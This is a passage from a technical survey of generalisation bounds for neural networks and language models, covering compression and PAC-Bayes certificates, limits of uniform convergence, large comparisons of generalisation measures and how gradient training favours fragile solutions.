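They divide the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them, keeping the fifth for testing. On this fifth part they measure how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, and how often it disagrees with the network that supplied the features. They then measure how often this network disagrees with the final one, trained on all the data, using fresh inputs without labels. If the final network is wrong on an image, at least one of these three things must have happened. Its error is therefore at most

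nearest-neighbour error + disagreement with the classifier + disagreement between the two networks

Each term includes an allowance for sampling error. The calculation also accounts for repeating the procedure with each fifth of the data and choosing the best result.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, or 8.7 per cent in total. The sampling allowances raise this to about 12 per cent, close to the reported bound of 12.4. The third rate is a measured form of algorithmic stability, because it shows how much the predictions change when a fifth of the training data is missing. Measuring it avoids the worst-case growth factors in the theory, but requires five extra training runs and fresh inputs. Göring and colleagues used the standard test images, without their labels, as the fresh inputs.

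The table compares their results with earlier certificates. All figures are percentages. The gaps are taken from the paper, so rounding can make them differ slightly from gaps calculated from the other columns.

| Data | Certificate | What the bound covers | Test error | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy (2017) | Noisy network | 2.5 | 17 | 14.5 |
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues (2019) | Compressed network | 1 | 46 | 45 |
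| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) | Noisy network | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | Compressed network | 1 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Deployed network | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | Compressed network | Not given | 58.2 | Not given |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Deployed network, through a surrogate | 5.8 | 17.4 | 11.5 |
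| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Deployed network | 4.7 | 13.0 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Deployed network | 4.3 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues, image transformer | Deployed network | 12.3 | 31.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | Compressed network | Not given | 94.6 | Not given |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Deployed network | 19.4 | 44.6 | 25.2 |
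| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues, image transformer | Deployed network | 37.1 | 99.3 | 62.3 |

The bound of 44.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 is less than half the earlier bound and applies to the unmodified network, but it is still more than twice the test error. The method fails for the image transformer because the three terms, with their allowances, are 43.7, 20.2 and 35.4 per cent, which add up to 99.3 per cent, more than the 99 per cent error of guessing. The transformer's predictions depended strongly on which images it had trained on, and its features did not group the classes cleanly.

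An experiment with noise suggests why bounds based on weights are often looser. Göring and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 67 per cent, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using the noisy features still reached 84 per cent. The final layer, which turns features into a prediction, was therefore more sensitive to the noise than the features were. This sensitivity loosens a PAC-Bayes bound for the whole noisy network, either by raising the error or by requiring less noise, which increases the divergence.

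The bounds are much tighter when the features come from a network pretrained on other data. With features from DINOv2, a large image model, the bound was 1.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 23.1 per cent on ImageNet, against measured errors of 0.9 and 20.9 per cent. These certificates cover the nearest-neighbour classifier, not a network's own final layer. Only the reference images for the vote come from the new dataset, so the certificate is essentially a test on about 10,000 held-out images.

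### Language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats, so a bound below 11 is not vacuous. A single token given a probability near zero could make the loss arbitrarily large, so researchers usually cap it by mixing a small amount of even guessing into every prediction.

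Early bounds for language models treated each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A useful bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which made it perform much worse. They count tokens instead of documents. Training that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes b bits after rounding, describing the model takes about c = (b ln 2)/20 nats per training token, which is roughly 1/9 for b = 3.

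The bound then limits the loss of the rounded model to

training loss + c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + loss from rounding

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Finzi and colleagues give typical values for the four added terms of about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1 nats, which come to 1.8. With a training loss of around 2, the bound is about 3.8 nats. This is far better than guessing, but it corresponds to a typical probability of only 2 per cent for the correct token, where the training loss corresponds to 14 per cent.

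Error bounds have been computed for Pythia, a family of open models, with each parameter rounded to 4 bits. The bounds apply to the rounded model after its predictions are mixed with some uniform guessing. Unusually, they concern newly sampled next tokens after passages already in the training data, and do not directly cover new documents.

Qiu and colleagues obtain a shorter description by recording how to train a model instead of its weights. A student model repeatedly proposes random batches of text, and a teacher, which trains on real text, selects one for the student to train on. Anyone with the same starting weights and random seed can rebuild the student from the list of selections. If the teacher accepts about one proposal in 1,000, recording each selection takes about 10 bits. The description's length depends on how much the teacher and student disagree, so a larger model does not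 automatically need a longer description.

For language models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, this code takes about one bit per parameter. With the same typical value of Σ and no loss from rounding, the formula above then gives a gap of about 0.7 nats instead of 1.8. In the experiments, the bound became tighter as the models grew. It was also tighter than the bound that 4-bit rounding would give if rounding did no harm. But the guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher, and calculating the description length takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

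Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, bound the loss of GPT-2 Small using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound includes a penalty for the choice of which dictionary features are available. It is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, after mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing and replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

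This certificate is calculated with the model frozen, using 70,000 separate sequences of 32 tokens rather than the training data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that an ordinary test-set bound would be tighter, and its margin on these sequences would be less than 0.1 bits.

Most of the looseness comes from the proof's crude count of the ways to choose which features are in use. Of the 24,576 features, 24,399 are in use, so choosing them is the same as choosing 177 to leave out. Counting those choices exactly would cut the penalty from about 7 bits to about 1.4.

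Other recent certificates cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model learns to produce answers that a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The original model exists before this training starts, so the bound's complexity penalty covers only the change to its weights. They first train a teacher without extreme compression, then train a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five levels.

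A language model's answers are partly random, which the usual compression bound does not allow for. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the random numbers as part of the input, so that the question, the random numbers and the model together determine each answer. Sampling 64 answers per question made the remaining uncertainty from this randomness negligible.

The bound here is a lower limit on accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, it was within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 per cent. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, but the teacher has no such bound.

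Large datasets helped, with roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks in each area. The guarantee holds only for new tasks from the same source. It also requires the original model to be independent of the tasks used in the bound, which isn't true if the model's earlier training data included them.

### The comparison with a test set

A bound computed from a test set needs no term for describing the model, so C = 0 in the compression formula. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is √(3.0/20,000) = 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound when errors are rare. For a network that is wrong on 4.3 per cent of 10,000 test images, it gives an upper limit of just under 4.7 per cent.

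Göring and colleagues certified a ResNet-50 with the same test error and obtained a bound of 12.4 per cent, using the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without their labels. With the labels, the same images would have reduced the gap between the bound and the test error from 8 points to less than half a point. The certificate can still be useful when new images are easy to collect but labels are expensive.

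Reusing the same test examples weakens a test-set bound. The 1.2-point margin is valid only if nobody chose the network by its test score. If 1,000 networks are fixed before testing and the one with the best test score is chosen, the margin rises to 2.2 points. Even the wider margin does not cover the common practice of designing each new network after seeing the test scores of earlier ones.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses a compression bound to estimate how much an AI research agent can overfit a validation set. The agent can consult the validation set as often as it likes, but must summarise what it learned in a short message. A second system rebuilds the model from only the message and the training data. The bound depends on the number of possible messages and not on how often the agent consulted the validation set. With 10,000 validation examples and a vocabulary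 of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token message gives a margin of about 11 percentage points. The bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although most strings would make no sense as instructions.

The most direct practical advantage of bounds computed from training data is that every labelled example can be used for training. These bounds hold simultaneously for every model they cover, so they remain valid however long the search among those models takes. They might also help explain why a network generalises, which a test score is not designed to do.

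That advantage is hard to realise with the square-root formula. Suppose the alternative is to set aside a fifth of the labelled data as a test set. The model's description must then fit in about 17 bits, whatever the size of the dataset, for the penalty of a compression bound on the full dataset to match the test set's margin at 95 per cent confidence. Seventeen bits are enough to pick one model from a list of about 130,000, or just enough to store one 16-bit weight.

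## Whether generalisation bounds can guide design choices

A labelled test set usually gives a tighter limit on a network's error than a generalisation bound does, and it can also compare trained networks. A bound is therefore useful in design only if it offers something more, such as a way to compare options before training them all or an explanation that carries over to new problems.

### What guidance requires

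A bound used for design must rank the options in the same order as their true errors. It should change when a design choice affects the error, and stay roughly the same when a choice makes no difference. It does not have to be tight. Suppose a designer can compute two valid bounds for each of three networks (all figures are percentages):

| Network | True error | Loose bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
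| A | 5 | 200 | 9.0 |
| B | 6 | 240 | 8.5 |
| C | 8 | 320 | 8.2 |

Choosing the network with the lowest loose bound gives A, the best of the three, even though that bound is vacuous. The tight bound is never more than four points above the true error, but it is lowest for C, the worst network.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list seven requirements for a good bound. It should track how the error changes with the dataset, the number of training examples, the architecture and the optimiser. It should be close to the true error, quick to compute and rigorously proved. They argue that which requirements matter most depends on the decision. A bound used to choose an architecture must rank architectures correctly, while one used to decide whether to collect more data must show how the error falls as the training set grows.

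### Bounds that grow with more data

Some well-known generalisation bounds can increase with more training data even as test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, using SGD with a batch size of 1. With m training examples, the test error fell as m^(−0.43), so ten times as much data cut it by a factor of 2.7. Two bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as m^0.68, or by a factor of about 4.8 or more for the same increase in data.

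These bounds have √m in the denominator, where m is the number of training examples, but their numerators also grew with m. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input) grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds scaled better with m when batches were larger. Older bounds based on counting parameters are also vacuous, but they shrink as data are added.

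### How uniform convergence can fail

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds and most others. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and expected error for every model in a class at once, as the bound for |H| candidate models does. Researchers usually tighten it by removing models that the training algorithm would never choose. Nagarajan and Kolter construct cases in which the class contains only models that training produces, all with tiny test errors, and the bound is still nearly vacuous.

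Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part s and a noise part z. The signal is s = 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise has D coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 32/D, and has nothing to do with the label. The classifier predicts the sign of w·s + v·z. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size 1 on each of the m examples gives

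w = 2mu

v = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y_m z_m

On any input, the signal contributes w·s = 4my‖u‖² = 4y, which has the correct sign. With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the noise in a new input adds a random term with standard deviation about 1. The classifier is wrong only when the noise term outweighs the signal, which happens for about 4 inputs in 100,000.

On a training example, v also contains that example's noise, which adds about 32y to the output. The total is about 36y, so the training error is zero. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. Yet Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this reversed training set was as likely to occur as the original.

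A uniform bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can exclude a fraction δ of the possible training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every model. If δ is at most 1/4, the excluded sets and their reversed versions together make up at most half of the total, so some training set remains along with its reversed version. The classifier trained on the original set has an expected error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed set, so a uniform bound that covers both sets must be close to 1.

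Setting v to zero would leave a simple classifier with a small bound, but that bound would not apply to the trained classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an experiment with a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate two spheres of slightly different radius. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point, although its test error was small.

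The result covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be from the expected error in either direction. Nagarajan and Kolter show that it also applies to the usual PAC-Bayes bounds. It would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, if one were found, and it does not rule out that two-sided bounds could succeed for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

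Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, respond by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate model. The original model's generalisation gap equals the surrogate's gap plus the differences between the two models in expected and training error. In linear regression with more features than examples, their surrogate is the model that the same method would have learned from labels without noise. Uniform convergence fails for the original model but works for the surrogate, and a separate argument accounts for the difference between them. They treat an example modelled on the linear classifier in a similar way. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of an explanation, but someone has to find a suitable surrogate for each problem.

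In a later thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) also develops a method that estimates a network's error from unlabelled data without measuring the network's complexity.

### Limits on tightness

A more general limit applies to every bound computed only from the training data and the trained model, whatever technique its proof uses. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no such bound is uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, where a model is too flexible for the training data alone to determine the right answer. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data.

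Suppose a network that can fit any labelling trains on 5,000 of 10,000 photographs, each with one of two possible labels, and gets all 5,000 right. If its answers for the other 5,000 are also correct, its error over the whole collection is zero. If the labels of those 5,000 were chosen by coin flip, it gets about half of them wrong and its overall error is about 25 per cent. The training data and the network are identical in both cases, so any formula based only on them gives the same number, which must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the cases. A valid upper bound has to allow for the 25 per cent, so it is loose when the error is zero.

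Gastpar and colleagues prove a similar limit whenever the number of examples is at most half the model class's VC dimension, and show that it affects many combinations of algorithm and labelling. They think it applies to bounds based on norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes, but acknowledge that other researchers may disagree. The limit does not apply to a validation set, because a validation set supplies new labelled data.

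#### Bounds that use the training algorithm

Some bounds, such as those based on algorithmic stability, also use knowledge of the training algorithm, which can make the error easier to estimate. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same model, the training error is a good estimate of the expected error, but the algorithm learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between learning well and having an error that is easy to estimate.

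They illustrate it with parity functions, which check whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm chooses from a certain family of parity functions whenever a member fits the data. If the true function belongs to the family, the algorithm can learn it. But a function outside the family can produce the same training data, and the algorithm then picks a function that is wrong on half of all inputs. Even someone who knows the algorithm completely cannot tell which case applies.

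With fewer examples than input bits, any estimate of such an algorithm's error has at least a 14 per cent chance of being off by at least 25 percentage points. In a version with 11 possible labels, the estimate has a more than 40 per cent chance of being off by about 45 points.

#### Real data are not arbitrary

In practice, though, people rarely train networks on arbitrary labellings. Simon and colleagues describe structure that many real datasets share. For example, images and sounds have similar patterns of detail at different scales, and word frequencies follow nearly the same law across languages. Networks that suit this structure can do well on many tasks even though they would fail on most conceivable ones.

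Gastpar and colleagues accept that a bound can be tight if it assumes something about the data or the algorithm, and recommend stating the assumption explicitly. It is hard to find an assumption that is both precise enough for a proof and true of photographs or text. Simon and colleagues concede that real data distributions have so far proved hard to describe simply.

These theorems also concern how tight the bounds are, not how well they rank designs. A loose bound might still rank designs correctly on ordinary datasets, which experiments can test.

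### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

A generalisation measure is a number that is supposed to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. Some measures come from proved bounds, often without their constants, and others come from experience. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. For the main experiment, they trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training at the same low loss each time, so that differences in training loss would not reveal which networks had larger gaps.

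They scored each measure by comparing pairs of networks. The score is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair incorrectly, and about 0 if it does no better than chance. A measure can get a good overall score by tracking one influential setting, such as depth. They therefore also calculated a controlled score, which compares networks that differ in only one setting and then averages the results over all seven settings.

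| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score | Score when only depth changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.141 |
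| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 |

The spectral bound ranked most pairs in the wrong order, so a designer would have done better by choosing the network with the larger bound. The best measure was a form of sharpness based on how much the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10 per cent. Its controlled score was slightly higher than that of the last row, which uses the true gap plus noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

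The same experiment also compared the sharpness measure with common rules of thumb. The rule that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap scored 0.733, against 0.762 for the sharpness measure. For weight decay, the corresponding scores were 0.735 and 0.741. For dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the rule that more is better scored 0.969, against 0.148 for the sharpness measure. The rules of thumb require no calculation, whereas the sharpness measure requires a trained network. The measure's advantage is that one formula covers all seven settings, including optimiser and width, for which the usual rules predicted little.

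#### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked at the worst case for 24 measures because an average can hide consistent failures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and varied the learning rate, width, depth, training-set size and dataset. Each test changed one of these, such as the depth from two to three, and used ten random seeds for each setting. They checked whether the measure and the generalisation gap moved in the same direction, discarding differences too small to distinguish from noise.

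Each of the 24 measures failed completely in at least one test, predicting the wrong direction for every pair of networks. Most handled changes in training-set size well, but changes in depth were much harder. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth changed from three to four but failed completely when it changed from four to five. Width usually affected the generalisation gap too little to test the measures, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after the noisy ones were removed.

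The worst case is a severe standard because a single failure among many tests gives the maximum error. A designer could still use a measure that fails rarely, if the failures were predictable. But the two studies disagree even on average performance. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than chance. They point out that most networks in the earlier study used dropout and theirs did not. A measure that works for one training recipe may therefore fail for another.

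Correlation also does not show that improving a measure will improve the network. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. One valid bound on its error grows with the length of its weight vector. Halving all the weights after training would halve that length without changing any prediction, so the length is informative only because of how the training method sets it.

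### Measures that change when the error does not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, test whether small changes to training can drastically change a generalisation measure's value or trend while barely affecting the error. They call a measure fragile if this happens. Their main example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The network a·ReLU(bx) has only one path, and the product ab is the same for (a, b) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10). The path norm therefore avoids the rescaling objection to sharpness.

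They trained a ResNet-50 on up to 50,000 small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The test error was similar in all three setups, but the path norm was not:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with little data | Change as data are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | About 0.1 | Rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls about ten-thousandfold |

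Changing Adam's learning rate also reversed the effect that randomising more of the labels had on the path norm. In another experiment, the path norm kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data. It fell slowly with SGD and rose about a hundredfold with Adam.

Similar errors do not prove that the networks learned the same function, so some of this variation could reflect real differences. Zhang and Louis remove that doubt for other cases, in networks whose normalisation layers cancel out the scale of the weights. They prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay can be matched by one with a growing learning rate and a suitable weight-decay schedule. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in one can be far larger. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights can then rise by orders of magnitude without any prediction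 changing.

However, a stable measure can still rank networks wrongly. The number of parameters counts as stable in the audit because it hardly varies between networks with similar errors, but it ranked networks of different depths almost exactly backwards in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

#### Measures that do not change enough

One PAC-Bayes measure was less affected by changes to the optimiser, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' errors on these datasets were very different and fell at different rates as data were added.

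Zhang and Louis found a similar problem in the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which are among the tightest available. The complexity term, which measures how much information the compressed network contains, stayed almost flat as the training set grew, and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound still shrinks with more data because it divides this term by the number of examples, n. If the term is 1,000, for example, the penalty √(1,000/2n) falls from 0.22 with 10,000 examples to 0.10 with 50,000. But it falls by the same amount on any dataset, regardless of how much the extra examples help.

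Most of the bound's information about the dataset came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose towards that network's test error as data were added. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound may be more informative about the quality of the compression than about why the original network generalises. This does not make the bound invalid, and a nearly constant complexity term is unsurprising when the compression method fixes the number of trainable directions in advance.

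### Counting functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis recommend measures based on the functions a network can compute rather than on its weights. Their example is the bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis, which depends on one quantity, the probability F that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. F is extremely small, but larger when the architecture tends towards functions that fit the data.

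The bound follows from PAC-Bayes. Let the prior be the distribution of random starting weights, and let the posterior be the same distribution restricted to weights that fit the data. The divergence between them is then exactly ln(1/F). Since the training error is zero, the sharper PAC-Bayes inequality becomes

error on new data ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/F) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n)

apart from small differences in the logarithmic term. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and F = e^(−1,000), the limit is about 9.6 per cent. If the examples instead have two classes and random labels, F is typically no more than about 2^(−10,000), because there are 2^10,000 possible labellings and their probabilities add up to 1. The limit is then about 50 per cent, which is what guessing achieves. The same architecture thus gets a useful bound on real labels and a vacuous one on random labels.

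Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was non-vacuous and tracked differences between datasets, the effect of training-set size and many differences between architectures, including how they pool neighbouring image features. They also proved that, if the error falls as a power of the number of examples, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible once there are enough examples.

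These properties are useful for choosing an architecture or deciding how much data to collect. The bound cannot help to choose an optimiser or learning rate, because F does not depend on how training finds the weights. The bound also does not capture the effect of width. Researchers have to estimate F with a Gaussian process, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The estimate therefore leaves out feature learning, which can matter a great deal in practice. The bound applies to a random network drawn from those that fit the data, not necessarily to the one that SGD finds. The experiments used two-class versions of the datasets.

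#### Whether a measure should depend on the optimiser

One objection to the fragility audit is that the optimiser influences what a network learns, and a measure that ignores training would miss this influence. In the small example with features (1, 2), rewriting each weight as a square was enough to change which solution gradient descent found.

Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes. They object only when it changes greatly while the error and predictions stay nearly the same, and they suggest comparing networks at matching stages, such as when each first fits all its training data. This standard is reasonable, but none of the measures discussed here clearly meets it. The path norm changes greatly with the optimiser but does not indicate which optimiser is better, and the function-space bound does not change with the optimiser at all.

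### Designs that a bound has changed

The most direct way to use a bound in design is to make it the training objective. In PAC-Bayes training, gradient descent minimises the loss of a network with noisy weights, plus a penalty for the divergence of the weight distribution from the prior. It adjusts the centre of each weight's distribution and the amount of noise. Weights that have little effect on the predictions can stay close to the prior, which lowers the penalty.

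Dziugaite and Roy, and later Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, trained their noisy MNIST networks by optimising a bound. The bound clearly shaped these networks, but the main benefit was a better certificate rather than a more accurate network. The network from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues made more than twice as many test errors as a conventionally trained ResNet-18, although the two had different architectures. Zhang and Louis also mention a concern that optimising a bound tightens it without giving more insight into generalisation.

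Certificates can be more useful in robotics, where failures can do serious damage. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) uses a PAC-Bayes bound to choose a robot's control policy, treating each training environment as one example. In a navigation task, the obstacles were usually smaller in training than in testing, and the bound allowed for this difference. After training in 5,000 environments, the robot had a guaranteed average success rate of 80.3 per cent.

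Bounds can suggest quicker ways to compare designs. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) derives PAC-Bayes bounds for models trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples) and for models with built-in invariances, such as giving the same answer when the points of a three-dimensional shape are listed in a different order. The thesis also links training speed to the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the training set before training.

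The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to each new example after learning from the earlier ones. For instance, if the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36. A model that starts predicting well after fewer examples therefore has a higher marginal likelihood. Lyle uses this to build estimators that need only the losses recorded during training, and ranks image architectures with similar estimators. The theory covers simpler models and extends to neural networks only by analogy, so it doesn't guarantee the ranking.

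Other methods use a quantity from a bound without its guarantee. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) notes that measures computed separately for each layer have helped researchers develop tuning and optimisation algorithms. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains networks to tolerate small changes to their weights, developed from work on flat minima.

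Jiang and colleagues argue that adding a generalisation measure to the training loss is a poor way to test the measure. If the network does not improve, the new term may have made optimisation harder, or ordinary training may already have been keeping the measure low. If the network does improve, it is still hard to tell whether the theory behind the measure was right, because the new term can change other properties of the network at the same time.

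### Predicting training instead of bounding its outcome

Simon and colleagues favour a different kind of theory, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. It would predict measurable quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness during training, for typical networks and data. They value accurate predictions of average behaviour above rigorous worst-case bounds. The central flow is one of their examples, and experiments can show directly when its predictions are wrong.

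A clear example of practical guidance from theory concerns the learning rate. In a standard transformer, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Maximal update parameterisation (μP) multiplies settings such as the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights by fixed powers of the width. Theorists chose these powers so that the network's features would keep changing during training at any width. The best learning rate then stays almost constant as width grows, so engineers can tune it on a narrow model and reuse it for a wide one.

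μP saves computation in practice by helping to find a good learning rate, and few generalisation bounds save as much. However, it does not bound the trained network's error. The theory behind it describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

Simon and colleagues accept the view from statistical learning theory that networks probably generalise because of a bias towards simple functions, but argue that explaining this bias requires a close study of training and of natural data. The failures of existing measures support this argument. For example, the spectral bound leaves out whatever causes deeper networks to generalise better in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

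Researchers who work on bounds had already answered some of this criticism. A common defence is that loose bounds can still identify the right trends or inspire new algorithms. Dziugaite and colleagues reject this as a general defence because many bounds get the trends wrong. Gastpar and colleagues make a stronger case, arguing that a good bound is a theory of when learning works, can apply across a wide range of conditions and can inform new designs. Valle-Pérez and Louis add that a proof gives the most confidence if its assumptions hold, but accept that speed may matter more than rigour in practice.

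The two approaches therefore suit different decisions. When choosing a learning rate, a prediction that is usually right is enough, because a mistake can be fixed with another training run. When deciding whether a robot is safe to use, the chance of a rare failure matters more, and a valid bound can be useful even if it is loose. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in some small or specially constructed cases, and want the conditions under which it applies to be stated. Most design choices resemble choosing a learning rate, and for these, validation data and tested scaling rules currently give better guidance than generalisation bounds.

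## Why gradient training often finds fragile solutions

A network with a low average error can still be easy to attack, even when a more robust network would fit the same data. Several results trace this fragility to the kind of solutions that gradient training tends to find.

### Margins in linear classifiers

A linear classifier with weights w labels an input x as 1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling it lowers the logistic loss without changing any prediction, so the weights keep growing during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

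This happens because the loss on a correctly classified example falls almost exponentially as y(w·x) grows. If two correctly classified examples are at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary, the exponential loss gives the nearer one about 3 times as much weight in the gradient when w has length 1, and about 22,000 times as much when w has length 10. Late in training, the nearest examples alone determine where the boundary moves.

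The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin supports standard generalisation bounds for linear classifiers. The margin is also the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that flips the prediction on any training example, so the maximum-margin classifier is the most robust linear classifier on the training set. Real networks are nevertheless fragile, so the linear case cannot fully explain their behaviour.

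### Margins in parameter space

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the theory to H-homogeneous networks, whose output grows as the H-th power of the size of the weights. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin keeps rising. The normalised margin is the smallest value of y times the output on any training example, divided by ‖θ‖^H. Under gradient flow, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of this problem:

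minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

A stationary point satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a constrained minimum, but it need not be even a local minimum.

The optimisation problem favours small weights, regardless of how far an input must move before the prediction changes. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which keeping weights small conflicts with making predictions robust. The example has 100 training inputs, each with the value 10 in its own coordinate and zero in the other 99. Half are labelled 1 and half −1. Two networks each use one neuron per training input and add or subtract that neuron's output according to the input's label.

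| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron j computes | ReLU(0.2xⱼ − 1) | ReLU(0.1xⱼ) |
| Output on training examples | 1 or −1, all correct | 1 or −1, all correct |
| Squared norm of all parameters | 204 | 101 |
| Change that flips a prediction | At least 5 | 2.8 is enough |

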